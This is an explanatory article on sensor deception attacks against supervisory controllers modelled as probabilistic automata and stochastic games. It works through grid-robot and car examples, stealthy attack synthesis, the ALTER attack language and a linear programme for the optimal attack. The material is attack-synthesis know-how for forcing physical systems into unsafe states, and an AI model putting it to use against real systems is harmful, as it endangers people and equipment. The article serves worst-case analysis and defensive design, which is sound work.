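# Sensor attacks on autonomous systems modelled as probabilistic automata and stochastic games: driving a system into an unsafe state or luring it to a decoy

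## What does a model of a sensor attack contain?

In a sensor attack, an attacker falsifies the measurements that a machine's controller relies on, without altering the controller's program or the motors. The controller still applies its rules correctly, but to false measurements, so it can steer a vehicle into an obstacle or a robot to a place the attacker has picked. Control theorists first studied such attacks on models without probabilities. With those models, they could show that an attack might succeed but not how often. *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks for Systems Modeled as Probabilistic Automata*, a paper by Meira-Góes, Kwong and Lafortune for the 2019 American Control Conference, considers systems whose behaviour is partly random, where one can calculate an attack's probability of success and look for the attack that maximises it.

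In these models, a physical system, called the plant, produces discrete events such as "moved east". Sensors report the events to a controller, the controller decides what may or should happen next, and the plant produces another event. The attacker sits between the sensors and the controller. *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker read every event the sensors report and erase or forge reports of some events, called compromised events. An attack function specifies what reaches the controller for each history of real events.

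A second line carries commands from the controller back to the plant. An attacker on that line could enable an event that the controller had disabled. *A framework for the analysis of supervised discrete event systems under attack* (2020) treats this as a separate kind of attack, on the actuators. In models of sensor attacks, commands reach the plant unaltered.

### The plant and its supervisor

A probabilistic automaton can describe the plant. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of events, a starting state, and a probability P(x, e, y) that event e occurs in state x and takes the plant to state y. In the 2019 paper, the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the state and event determine the next state, so only the event is random. The paper's example is a robot on a two-by-two grid. From any cell it can make two moves, each with probability 1/2. The probability of a sequence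 of moves is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves.

Without a supervisor, this robot wanders and eventually enters the one cell that holds an obstacle. A supervisor is a controller that prevents this by watching the events and, after each one, issuing the set of events that the plant may produce next. It can forbid only controllable events, so uncontrollable ones, such as a gust of wind, are in every set it issues. Formally, a supervisor is a function from sequences of reported events to sets of permitted events. A small automaton can implement this function. Each report moves the automaton to a new state, which determines the permitted set. The grid robot starts in the south-west cell and the obstacle fills the north-east one, so the supervisor forbids "east" after the report "moved north" and forbids "north" after "moved east".

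Forbidding an event changes the probabilities of the others. Meira-Góes and colleagues take the rule for this from work by Kumar and Garg in 2001. If the plant is in state x and the supervisor in internal state q, an event e that is both possible in x and permitted in q occurs with probability

$$P(e \mid x, q) = \frac{P_e(x)}{\sum_{e'} P_{e'}(x)},$$

where $P_e(x)$ is the original probability of e in x, and the sum runs over all events that are possible in x and permitted in q. The rule scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.

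*Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes, 2025) gives an example with two cars on a road, where the state is the distance between them. At distance 1, the gap closes with probability 0.1, widens with probability 0.1 and stays the same with probability 0.8. Closing it means a collision, so the supervisor forbids that event. The model then divides the probabilities of the other two events by their sum, 0.9, which gives about 0.111 for widening and 0.889 for staying the same. Staying the same is still eight times as likely as widening. This calculation assumes that when the supervisor blocks one event, another happens in that step instead, and that the relative probabilities of the remaining events don't change.

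That assumption matters when reports go missing. Suppose the grid robot moves east from its starting cell and the attacker erases the report. The supervisor's internal state still corresponds to the starting cell, so it permits moves north and east. From its real cell, the robot can move only north or back west. North is the only move both possible and permitted, so the probability of moving north, where the obstacle is, rises from 1/2 to 1.

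### Decision processes and finite-state controllers

A supervisor only restricts what the plant can do, but many robots have a controller that issues commands, and the robot may not carry them out exactly. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, use a grid robot that, on the command "north", reaches the cell to the north with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A policy assigns an action to every state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

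An MDP is also a game with one player. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) presents it as a two-player game with random moves in which one player controls no states. The 2019 paper on sensor attacks calls it a "one-and-a-half-player game", counting chance as the half. In that paper, the player is the attacker, who chooses which sensor reports to erase or forge, while the plant and supervisor are fixed.

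In an MDP, the decision-maker can observe the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it instead receives an observation O(s) when the system enters state s. The function O maps states to a finite set of observations, and several states may share one observation. For example, the grid robot of Rahmani and colleagues locates itself with seven range sensors, each covering part of the grid. All the uncovered cells produce the same blank reading, so the robot cannot tell from that reading which of them it is in.

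A finite-state controller determines how the robot responds to such readings. It has a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two tables. When the controller is at node n and receives observation o, the first table gives an action γ(n, o) and the second gives the next node δ(n, o). The robot carries out the action and moves probabilistically to a next state, which emits a new observation, and the controller looks up both tables again. In the grid example, the current node depends on which sensor last gave a reading, and it determines whether the robot goes east or north in a blank cell. A false reading therefore causes a wrong action immediately and also puts the controller at a wrong node, which governs the robot's moves across the blank cells that follow.

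The controller determines every action, so the only choice left in this model is how the attacker falsifies the observations. The pairs of a grid position and a memory node form a Markov chain, as do the pairs of a plant state and a supervisor state with the scaled probabilities. Once the attack is also fixed, the attacker's chance of success is a property of a Markov chain.

### The probability of ever reaching a state

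That property is the reachability probability, the probability that the system ever enters a given set of target states. The set may contain the unsafe states that the controller was meant to avoid, or a decoy state that the attacker has chosen. The calculation uses one equation per state. A target state has the value 1, and the value of any other state is the average of the values of its possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of moving to them.

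Take a robot in a corridor, with a pit as the target. At each step the robot stays in the corridor with probability 0.5, falls into the pit with probability 0.2, or rolls into a charging bay with probability 0.3, and it never leaves the bay. The equations are

$$v_{\text{pit}} = 1, \qquad v_{\text{corridor}} = 0.5\,v_{\text{corridor}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{pit}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{bay}}, \qquad v_{\text{bay}} = v_{\text{bay}}.$$

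The corridor's equation simplifies to v_corridor = 0.4 + 0.6 v_bay, and every value of v_bay satisfies the bay's equation. All three equations therefore hold when the corridor's value is 0.4 (with v_bay = 0), 0.7 (with v_bay = 0.5) or 1 (with v_bay = 1). Only 0.4 is the probability of falling into the pit, because adding up the steps gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 + ... = 0.4.

The remedy is to set the value to 0 in every state from which no path leads to the target. Finding these states requires knowing which moves are possible, but not their probabilities. Berthon and colleagues restate the textbook theorem that, with the target states set to 1 and the states that cannot reach the target set to 0, the equations for the remaining states, x = Ax + b, have exactly one solution. A holds the probabilities of moving among the remaining states, and b holds the probabilities of moving directly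 to the target. For the corridor, A is 0.5 and b is 0.2, so x = 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

In *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*, Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025) show by contradiction that the solution is unique. If there were two different solutions, one at least as large as the other everywhere, some state would have the largest gap between them. The gap at that state is an average of the gaps at the next states, and none of those can be larger, so they must all equal it. The same holds for every state reachable from there. None of these can be a target state, because both solutions have the value 1 at a target, which makes the gap zero. The chosen state therefore cannot reach the target. But both solutions have the value 0 at such states, so the gap there must also be zero, which contradicts the assumption that the solutions differ.

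For the two cars without a supervisor, the equations give a baseline collision probability of 2/3 from distance 1 and 1/3 from distance 2. The transition probabilities are the same at both distances, and the value at distance 3 is 0 because the front car is then permanently out of range. The supervisor reduces both collision probabilities to 0, as long as the reports are true.

A group of states can cause this problem, as can a single dead end. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, give an example with two non-target states, each of which leads to itself or the other with probability 1/2. The equations for these states hold whenever both have the same value. A fixed deadline removes the problem because a model that counts steps never returns to the same state, so one can compute the values backwards from the last step.

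Rahmani and colleagues omit the zeros from their printed equations and refer to a textbook for the solution method. Their robot stays in its goal cell once it arrives, so its probability of reaching the hazardous cell from there is zero. With no attack, it ends in the goal cell with probability 0.915 and in the hazardous cell with probability 0.085. If the goal cell's value were not fixed at zero, any probability of reaching the hazard from 0.085 up to 1 would satisfy the equations. The reported figure is 0.085, so their program evidently included the zero.

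While a player still has choices to make, the equation for a non-target state takes the best action instead of a given one:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

Setting the value to 0 in states that cannot reach the target no longer guarantees a unique solution. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, describe a state with two actions. One waits, and the other leads to the target with probability 1/2 and to a dead end otherwise. The equation for this state is V = max(V, 1/2), which every value from 1/2 upwards satisfies, and the value is not set to 0 because the state can reach the target. The true value is 1/2, the least solution, and reachability probabilities are the least solution in general. An algorithm that settles on a larger value may select the waiting action every time, so the player never reaches the target. One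 safe method starts from 0 everywhere and applies the equations repeatedly, so that the values rise towards the least solution. In the corridor, the values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in these models is usually well informed. Meira-Góes and colleagues (2020) assume that it knows both the plant and the supervisor, and that it observes everything the supervisor would observe. Rahmani and colleagues likewise assume that it knows the robot's strategy for choosing actions. However, the attacker can only corrupt sensor reports, often only those of certain sensors, so it can cause harm only through the controller's response. Real intruders may know less, but Meira-Góes and colleagues justify their assumption about observation as suitable for a worst-case analysis.

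People who want safe machines also compute the best attack on them, because it shows the worst case. If the best attack on a given set of sensors succeeds with probability 0.02, no attacker limited to those sensors can do better in that model, including one who knows less. If the probability is 0.9, the computed attack shows the sequence of false reports that the design cannot withstand. Meira-Góes and colleagues aim to help engineers find and repair such weaknesses. Rahmani and colleagues mention this use too, but their opening example reverses the roles. The robot is the intruder, and the defenders swap the colours of the beacons it steers by so that it heads for a guard tower instead of the ammunition store.

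## What may the attacker change, and when does an attack count as possible?

An intruder who has taken over one sensor can falsify that sensor's reports but has to let the other sensors' reports through. The 2019 paper by Meira-Góes and colleagues expresses this limit as a set of rules for the attack function.

### The attack function

Write $\Sigma_a$ for the set of compromised events and ε for the empty string. The attack function A takes the history s of real events and returns the string of reports that reaches the supervisor in place of the latest event. It follows three rules:

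- Before any event has occurred, A(ε) may be any string of compromised events, including the empty one.
- If the latest event is compromised, A(s) may again be any string of compromised events. The empty string erases the report, the event itself leaves the report as it was, and any other string replaces it.
- If the latest event e is not compromised, A(s) must begin with e. Any string of compromised events may follow.

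The supervisor receives these strings one after another. If event e follows history s, the full sequence of reports is

$$\hat{A}(se) = \hat{A}(s)\,A(se), \qquad \hat{A}(\varepsilon) = A(\varepsilon).$$

Because A depends on the whole history, the attacker can let an event's report through on one occasion and erase it on the next.

In one case, the robot is on the two-by-two grid and only "east" is compromised. The robot moves north, returns south and then moves east, and the attacker erases the last report.

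| Real history | A(history) | Reports received so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing |
| north | north | north |
| north, south | south | north, south |
| north, south, east | nothing | north, south |

According to the reports, the robot is back in its starting cell, so, as before, its next move is north into the obstacle.

The attacker had to pass on "north" and "south", but it could have added a forged "east" after either. If it had added one after "south", the supervisor would have permitted only a move west, which the robot cannot make from its starting cell. The robot would have been stuck, and in the paper's calculation the attacker's chance of success from that position is 0.

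### Complete and consistent attacks

An attack function A is complete if it has a value for every history that can arise under the attack, including histories that never occur in normal operation. For example, the grid robot normally never moves east and then north. It can do so once the attacker erases the report of the move east, so A must have a value for that history too.

An attack function is consistent if the supervisor never receives an event that it had itself disabled. Suppose that event e follows history s and the attacker sends the reports $t_1 t_2 \dots t_k$. Consistency requires

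$$t_{i+1} \in S\big(\hat{A}(s)\,t_1 \dots t_i\big) \quad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, k-1,$$

where S(r) is the set of events that the supervisor permits after receiving the reports r. The supervisor issues a new set after every report, including forged ones, so each forgery has to fit the set that the previous forgery produced. This is why the attacker cannot rescue the failed attack on the grid robot by forging "east" again, since the supervisor has just forbidden it. A genuine report that the attacker passes on first always satisfies the condition, because the plant could not have produced the event without the supervisor's permission.

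A consistent attack can still be noticed. A forged report of an uncontrollable event, such as a gust of wind, is always consistent, even if the robot's reported position is indoors. A monitor with a model of the plant could recognise that report as false.

### Attacks that avoid detection

*Stealthy deception attacks for cyber-physical systems* (Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2017) had already studied attackers who must avoid detection, using a model without probabilities. The 2020 paper by Meira-Góes and colleagues develops that model in full. The attacker aims to bring the plant into a critical state, which involves physical damage such as a collision or an overflowing tank. A supervisor may also forbid states that are not critical, but reaching one of those does not count as success.

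In the 2020 model, every attack must be admissible and stealthy. Admissibility corresponds to completeness and means that the attacker has a response to every sequence of observed events that can arise under the attack. Stealthiness means that the supervisor receives only sequences of reports that it could receive without an attacker. Detection is represented by an alarm state called "dead", which is added to the supervisor's automaton and reached when a report does not fit normal operation.

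A genuine report can also set off the alarm. After a false report, the plant may produce an uncontrollable event that could not occur at its reported position. If the attacker has not compromised that event, the attacker cannot hide the genuine report of it.

The 2020 model also allows unobservable events, which no sensor detects. The attacker cannot see these events either, so it may not know the plant's real state. For example, if the attacker leads a robot to the edge of a pit, the robot may slip in without any sensor detecting the fall, and the attacker then cannot tell whether the attack has succeeded.

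Meira-Góes and colleagues call an attack weak if some history that can arise under it ends in a critical state. They call it strong if, for some such history s, every possible history with the same observable events as s also ends in a critical state. The attacker then knows that it has succeeded if s occurs. Every strong attack is therefore also weak. When sensors report all events, no two histories have the same observable events, so the two conditions are the same.

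### How to find a stealthy attack

Meira-Góes and colleagues find these attacks by building a graph that they call an insertion-deletion attack structure. Each node records the set of states the plant may be in, as far as the attacker can tell, and the state the supervisor's automaton has reached from the reports. At some nodes the supervisor issues its set of permitted events, and at the others the plant or the attacker moves. An event that the attacker passes on unchanged updates both the set of possible plant states and the supervisor's state. A forged event updates only the supervisor's state, and an erased event updates only the set of possible plant states.

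In the paper's example, event a takes the plant from state 0 to state 1, and b then takes it to state 3. Event c would take it from state 1 to the critical state 2, so the supervisor forbids c after a and permits it only once b has followed. After a occurs, the attacker, who has compromised b, forges a report of b while the plant is still in state 1. The supervisor then permits c, and if c occurs, the plant enters the critical state. The supervisor has received a, b, c, a sequence it could also receive in normal operation.

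An algorithm builds the graph by adding every move available to the plant and the attacker. It stops following a branch when the supervisor reaches the alarm state or when every state the plant may be in is critical. It then deletes the alarm nodes and, step by step, the nodes from which the attacker cannot be sure of avoiding them. This pruning is a supervisory control problem in which the attacker takes the supervisor's role. The attacker's choices about compromised events are controllable, and events it has not compromised are uncontrollable.

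In the example, pruning removes the move of erasing b without replacing it in time. If the plant produces b and the attacker erases the report, the plant is in state 3, where a can occur again. If it does, the supervisor receives a second a with no b in between, and the alarm goes off. An attacker fast enough to forge a new b before a occurs can still erase the original safely.

The result therefore depends on how much the attacker can do before the plant moves again. The 2020 paper considers three cases. An unbounded attacker can send a string of any length before the plant moves, and a bounded attacker can make only a fixed number of changes. The plant can interrupt an interruptible attacker after any change, so the attack must remain stealthy wherever the interruption comes. The 2019 model assumes that the plant waits until the whole string has arrived, which is the assumption most favourable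 to the attacker. *Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations* (2016) rejects strings of arbitrary length as impossible in practice, because every event takes some time.

For an interruptible attacker, the pruned graph contains every stealthy attack. A strong attack exists exactly when the graph has a node at which every state the plant may be in is critical, and a weak attack exists exactly when it has one at which at least one such state is critical. To extract an attack, the algorithm finds the shortest path from the start to such a node, then adds responses to events that would take the plant off this path, because the attack would otherwise not be admissible. In the example, the plant may produce a real b before the attacker forges one, and the added response is to let the real b through.

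Uncertainty about the plant's state can make the graph very large. If sensors report every event, the graph has at most 2nm nodes for a plant with n states and a supervisor with m states, including the alarm state. If some events are unobservable, the graph must track sets of plant states, and the bound rises to $2^{n+1}m$. With ten plant states and five supervisor states, the bound rises from 100 to 10,240 nodes.

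### Likely and unlikely attacks

In the 2020 model, an attack succeeds if a single history leads to a critical state, however rarely that history occurs. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01. In either passage, the only possible next move is another step in the same direction, which takes the robot into a pit. The supervisor therefore forbids all further movement once it receives a report of either turn. The attacker has compromised both events.

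One attack erases the first report if it is "left" and passes on everything else. After a left turn, the supervisor is still in its junction state, so it permits both moves. The robot can only step left, into the pit, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.99. An attack that instead erases the first report if it is "right" succeeds with probability 0.01.

Without the probabilities, the two attacks differ only in the names of the events. Both are admissible and stealthy, and both reach a pit in two moves after one erasure. Both are also strong, because the attacker sees every move and knows when the robot has fallen. "Strong" describes what the attacker knows after a success, not how often the attack succeeds. Extraction by shortest path also ignores the probabilities because it counts only steps, so it would choose a two-step attack that works once in a hundred runs over a three-step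 attack that nearly always works.

Probabilities also help engineers compare two designs. In the 2019 paper, Meira-Góes and colleagues give two supervisors for the grid robot, both of which keep it away from the obstacle as long as the reports are true. If the attacker has compromised "east", the best attack succeeds with probability 1 against one supervisor and 1/2 against the other. A model without probabilities would show only that both are vulnerable.

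A negative answer from such a model is more informative. If no admissible, stealthy attack can reach a critical state, such attacks succeed with probability 0, whatever the probabilities of the individual events, so the analysis works even when nobody has measured them. *Resilience Against Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Control Layer*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, uses graph games to find attacks that might cause damage and Markov decision processes to find those most likely to. The 2019 paper takes the probabilistic approach and ranks complete and consistent attack functions by their probability of making the system unsafe, which it calls the winning level.

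### A wider choice of false reports

In the models of Meira-Góes and colleagues, the attacker can forge only compromised events. If "east" is compromised and "north" is not, the attacker can erase a report of "east" but cannot turn it into "north". *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2022) removes this restriction. Its model first appeared in a 2021 conference paper, and papers from 2026 call it ALTER (Attack Language for Transition-basEd Replacement).

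A transition is a move of the plant from one state to another by a particular event. For each transition open to attack, ALTER specifies a language (a set of strings), and the attacker may replace the event's report with any string in that language. The strings can contain any event that a sensor could report. Because each transition has its own language, the same event can be easier to falsify on one transition than on another.

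Zheng, Shu and Lin give an example in which the events α, λ and μ occur in that order and the attacker can falsify the reports of λ and μ. It can erase λ, leave it unchanged or add a μ after it, and it can leave μ unchanged or replace it with a fourth event, β. The supervisor may therefore receive any of six sequences, including α μ and α λ β. The attacker can report a false β even though it cannot alter the report of a real one.

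The paper presents earlier models of erasure, insertion and replacement as special cases. This is almost true of the attack function A. One can reproduce its rules by giving every transition with a compromised event the language of all strings of compromised events, and every other transition the language of strings that begin with the real event and continue with compromised ones. Only forgeries before the first real event are missing, because ALTER only replaces reports of events that have already occurred.

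An attack language lists the changes an attacker might make without selecting a strategy, which suits designers who want a supervisor to withstand all of them. *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of all strings of observable events when the designer knows nothing about the attacker. Any knowledge of the attacker makes the set smaller. A stealthy attacker, for example, has a much smaller language, because many changes would reveal the attacker. ALTER does not itself impose consistency or stealthiness, so a designer who assumes a stealthy attacker has to leave out the revealing strings. The paper treats constructing such languages from the attacker's side as a separate problem.

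The model also applies to questions other than safety. In *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) study whether an observer can tell secret histories from harmless ones. In their example, no sensor reports b, so the observer normally receives a, c when the real sequence is a, b, c, and a, f when it is a, f. If the attacker replaces c with f, the observer receives a, f in both cases. Like the 2020 model, ALTER has no probabilities, so it would treat the two attacks at the junction as equally possible.

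## How is the attack most likely to cause an unsafe state computed?

Even the robot on the two-by-two grid can move back and forth forever, so it has infinitely many histories of real events, and an exhaustive search for the best attack function would never finish. In 2019, Meira-Góes and colleagues made the search finite. They built a graph whose paths pair each history of real events with the reports the supervisor receives, then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the attacker's best choices.

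### Unsafe strings and the winning level

In the 2019 paper, a string of events is unsafe if the plant can produce it but would never do so under the supervisor with true reports. On the grid, "east, north" is unsafe because it ends in the obstacle's cell. Its continuation "east, north, south" is unsafe too, but the method counts only the shortest unsafe strings, which become unsafe with their last event. Write L(H) for the set of strings that the plant H can produce, and L(R/H) for those it can produce under the supervisor R with true reports. The shortest unsafe strings are then

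$$U = \{\, se \in L(H) : s \in L(R/H),\; se \notin L(R/H) \,\}.$$

The winning level of an attack function A is the total probability of these strings under the attack:

$$\text{win}_A = \sum_{s \in U} P_A(s),$$

where $P_A(s)$ is the probability that the plant's run begins with s when the attacker uses A.

Counting the longer strings as well would count some runs twice. Suppose the attacker erases every report of "east" and passes on everything else. The string "east, north" then has probability 1/2. So does "east, north, south", because the supervisor permits only a move south after the report "north". Both strings describe the same runs. No string in U is the beginning of another, so the strings in U describe separate runs and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

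For this attack, the shortest unsafe strings that can occur are "east, north", "north, south, east, north" and so on, with one more trip north and back each time. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the attack has a winning level of 1.

The definition treats everything the supervisor forbids as unsafe, although a supervisor may also forbid harmless moves. Meira-Góes and colleagues note that their technique can be adapted to such cases.

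The optimisation problem takes the plant H, the supervisor R and the set of compromised events $\Sigma_a$ as given. It asks for a complete and consistent attack function A* such that

$$\text{win}_{A^*} \ge \text{win}_A$$

for every other complete and consistent attack function A. The attack has no deadline and need not be stealthy, and false reports cost nothing, although *Synthesis of Optimal Multiobjective Attack Strategies for Controlled Systems* (2022) later added costs.

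### Building the game arena

The graph, which the paper calls an arena, has two kinds of vertices. At an attacker vertex (x, q, m), the attacker chooses what to do next. Here x is the plant's state, q is the supervisor's state, and m is the last report the supervisor received. At a chance vertex (x, q), the plant produces its next event at random.

The entry m is ε at the start, when there has been no report. It can also be a marker, $\varepsilon_e$, which means that the compromised event e has just occurred but the supervisor has not received a report of it. Three rules determine the edges:

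1. **Sending a report.** From (x, q, m), the attacker can send any compromised event e that the supervisor permits in state q. This leads to (x, q′, e), where q′ is the supervisor's next state. The plant stays in x.
2. **Waiting.** From (x, q, m), the attacker can let the plant move by going to the chance vertex (x, q). This requires at least one event that is both possible in x and permitted in q.
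3. **A real event.** From (x, q), each such event e occurs with the scaled probability P(e | x, q) and takes the plant to a new state x′. If the attacker has not compromised e, the report goes through and the supervisor moves as well, which leads to (x′, q′, e). If e is compromised, the supervisor stays where it is for the moment, which leads to (x′, q, $\varepsilon_e$).

These rules give the attacker the same options as an attack function. At a vertex marked $\varepsilon_e$, the attacker passes the report on by sending e, erases it by waiting, or replaces it by sending something else. To send a longer string, it uses the first rule several times before it waits. After an event that the attacker has not compromised, the supervisor already has the true report, so the attacker can only add to it. Every attack in the arena is consistent, because the first rule excludes reports of events that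 the supervisor has disabled.

The attacker's objective is to reach an unsafe vertex from the starting vertex. Once the plant is in an unsafe state, no further moves matter. A vertex can also lack moves because the plant is stuck and the attacker has nothing it may send. In both cases, the construction adds a loop so that every path can continue forever.

The paper's formal definition of an unsafe vertex is broader than its example. The formula makes a pair (x, q) unsafe if it never arises without an attack. Forging one report while the robot stands still would create such a pair, so the attacker would win. But the worked example counts only pairs with the robot in the obstacle's cell as unsafe, which is the sensible reading. If safety depended on the plant's history as well as its current state, each vertex would also have to record the state the supervisor would be in if all reports had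 been true.

The arena is a Markov decision process with the attacker as its only player, because a fixed automaton determines the supervisor's responses. If the supervisor could choose its responses, it would need vertices of its own, like the opponent who tries to stop the first player in the two-player games that Chatterjee and Henzinger describe in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*.

### The arena for the grid robot

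Meira-Góes and colleagues number the grid cells from 1 to 4. The robot starts in cell 1, with cell 2 to the east, cell 3 to the north and the obstacle in cell 4. Their first supervisor, R1, has three states. In state A it permits moves east and north. A report of "east" takes it to state B, where it permits only a move west, and a report of "north" takes it to state C, where it permits only a move south. Either return move takes the supervisor back to A. The attacker has compromised only "east" (rE in the paper).

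The three rules produce 14 vertices. The last report does not affect what can happen next, so it is enough to list the pairs of cell and supervisor state.

| Cell and supervisor state | Attacker's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, A) | wait | robot moves east to (2, A) or north to (3, C), each with probability 1/2 |
| (1, A) | forge "east" | (1, B), where the robot is stuck |
| (2, A) | erase "east" by waiting | robot moves north to (4, C), into the obstacle |
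| (2, A) | pass on "east" | (2, B) |
| (2, B) | wait | robot moves west to (1, A) |
| (3, C) | wait | robot moves south to (1, A) |

Let v be the attacker's best chance of success from (1, A). If the attacker waits and the robot moves east, erasing the report leads to the obstacle with certainty. If the robot moves north, it has to come back to cell 1, where the attacker's chance is again v. Waiting therefore gives

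$$v = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot v,$$

so v = 1. Forging "east" instead leaves the robot stuck, and the attacker's chance falls to 0.

These results match the values in the paper. Every vertex has the value 1 except the two in which the robot is in cell 1 and the supervisor is in state B, and those have the value 0.

A value of 1 means that the attack eventually succeeds with probability 1, though the first attempt may fail. Each round takes two moves, and with probability 1/2 the robot goes north and returns unharmed. The attack succeeds within two moves with probability 1/2 and within ten moves with probability 31/32. It takes four moves on average.

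The same calculation gives 1 if the attacker has compromised any one of the other three events. For example, an attacker who has compromised only "west" lets the robot move east and the true report through, then forges "west". The supervisor returns to state A and permits a move north while the robot is still in cell 2. Protecting up to three of the four sensors would not reduce the best attack's chance of success against R1.

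### The linear programme

In a larger arena, the attacker may have useful choices at many vertices, and the values depend on one another. A linear programme finds them all at once. It minimises or maximises a sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The one in the 2019 paper has a variable val(v) for each vertex v:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{v} \text{val}(v) \\
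\text{subject to}\quad & \text{val}(v) \ge \text{val}(u) && \text{for every edge from an attacker vertex } v \text{ to } u,\\
& \text{val}(v) = \sum_{u} \lambda(v,u)\,\text{val}(u) && \text{for every chance vertex } v,\\
& \text{val}(v) = 1 && \text{for every unsafe vertex } v,\\
& \text{val}(v) \ge 0 && \text{for every vertex } v.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here λ(v, u) is the probability of moving from the chance vertex v to u. Meira-Góes and colleagues adapt this programme from Condon's 1993 work and trace the result to Derman's 1970 book on Markov decision processes.

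The computation minimises the values, even though the attacker wants the largest chance of success, because the constraints only stop the values from being too small. An attacker vertex must have at least the value of each vertex the attacker could choose next, and therefore at least the value of the best one. Setting every variable to 1 would satisfy all the constraints in any arena, even where the true values are smaller.

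Suppose a set of values satisfies the constraints and the attacker follows any strategy. The value at the start is at least the average value after one step, which is at least the average value after two steps, and so on. After k steps, the runs that have reached an unsafe vertex have value 1 and the others have value at least 0, so the average is at least the probability that the attacker has succeeded within k steps. This is true for every k, so the value at the start is at least the strategy's overall probability of success.

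Every solution of the constraints is thus an upper bound on the probability any attacker can achieve. The true maximum probabilities also satisfy the constraints, so they are the smallest solution at every vertex, and minimising the sum of the variables finds them. In the grid's arena, setting every variable to 1 gives a sum of 14. The minimum is 12, because the values can drop to 0 at the two vertices where the robot is stuck.

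Minimising also removes the spurious solutions that loops cause, so the programme needs no separate search for the states that cannot reach the target.

An engineer can prove that no attack succeeds with probability above 0.02 by finding any values that satisfy the constraints and give the starting vertex at most 0.02. These upper bounds don't have to be the minimum values, and a simple program can check them one constraint at a time.

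### From values to an attack function

Once the values are known, the attacker can choose an edge to a vertex with the highest value. It doesn't need to remember how it reached its current vertex. The available moves and their probabilities depend only on that vertex, so a choice that is best there after one history is best after every other. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because it gives an average of the options' values, which is never above the best one. Chatterjee and Henzinger list strategies without memory or randomness as sufficient for reaching a target in a Markov decision process. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) restates the classic result that a single strategy of this kind achieves the maximum from every state.

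The attacker must still track the plant's real state and the state that the reports have produced in the supervisor. "Memoryless" means that nothing else about the past matters, so a table with one entry per attacker vertex can replace an attack function defined on infinitely many histories.

Choosing any edge with the highest value, as the paper suggests, does not always give the attacker the best chance of success. When the robot has just moved east, erasing the report and passing it on both lead to vertices with the value 1. Passing it on has this value because the robot returns to cell 1, where the attacker can try again. But an attacker who passes on the report every time never succeeds, just as the player in Xuan and Wang's example never reaches the target by always waiting. The same problem can arise if the supervisor permits an endless loop of forged reports, because sending another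 report may have the same value as stopping, yet the plant cannot move until the attacker stops.

Meira-Góes and colleagues' strategy for the grid avoids this problem because it erases the report. In general, one can break such ties by marking the unsafe vertices and working backwards from them. The procedure marks a chance vertex when one of its possible next vertices is marked, and an attacker vertex when one of its highest-valued edges leads to a marked vertex. The attacker then uses the edge that caused the marking. In the grid, the procedure reaches the choice to erase "east" before the choice to pass it on.

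A strategy chosen in this way achieves the computed values. The average value stays the same at each step. From any vertex with a positive value, the run has some chance of reaching an unsafe vertex within a limited number of steps, so with probability 1 it ends up either at an unsafe vertex or at a vertex with value 0. The average value at the end is therefore the probability of reaching an unsafe vertex, and it equals the value at the start.

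A strategy is turned into an attack function by following its path for a history s of real events. The output A(s) is the string of reports recorded at the attacker vertices since the last real event, with ε and $\varepsilon_e$ treated as empty strings. If the attacker has compromised only "west", the real event "east" leads from (1, A) to (2, B, east). The forged report "west" then leads to (2, A, west), where the attacker waits, so the attack function gives "east, west" for the history "east". If the attacker has compromised only "east" and erases it, the path goes from (1, A) to (2, A, $\varepsilon_{\text{east}}$), and the attack function gives the empty string.

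Meira-Góes and colleagues argue that the conversion also works in the other direction, so every complete and consistent attack function corresponds to a strategy in the arena. The winning level of an attack function then equals the value of its strategy at the starting vertex. It follows that an optimal strategy in the arena gives an optimal attack function, which is their main theorem. They prove the conversion from strategies to attack functions but, for lack of space, omit the proof on which the other direction depends.

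### How the method scales

With n plant states and m supervisor states, the arena has at most nm chance vertices. It has at most nm(e + c + 1) attacker vertices, where e is the number of events and c is the number of compromised events. For the grid with R1, these limits add up to 84 vertices, but the robot and attacker can reach only 14 of them.

The linear programme has one variable per vertex and can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the arena. Checking every memoryless strategy would take far longer, since 50 vertices with two choices each allow about 10¹⁵ strategies. But the arena can be very large. A plant with ten valves, each open or closed, has 1,024 states, and a supervisor of the same size brings the number of possible pairs of plant and supervisor states to more than a million.

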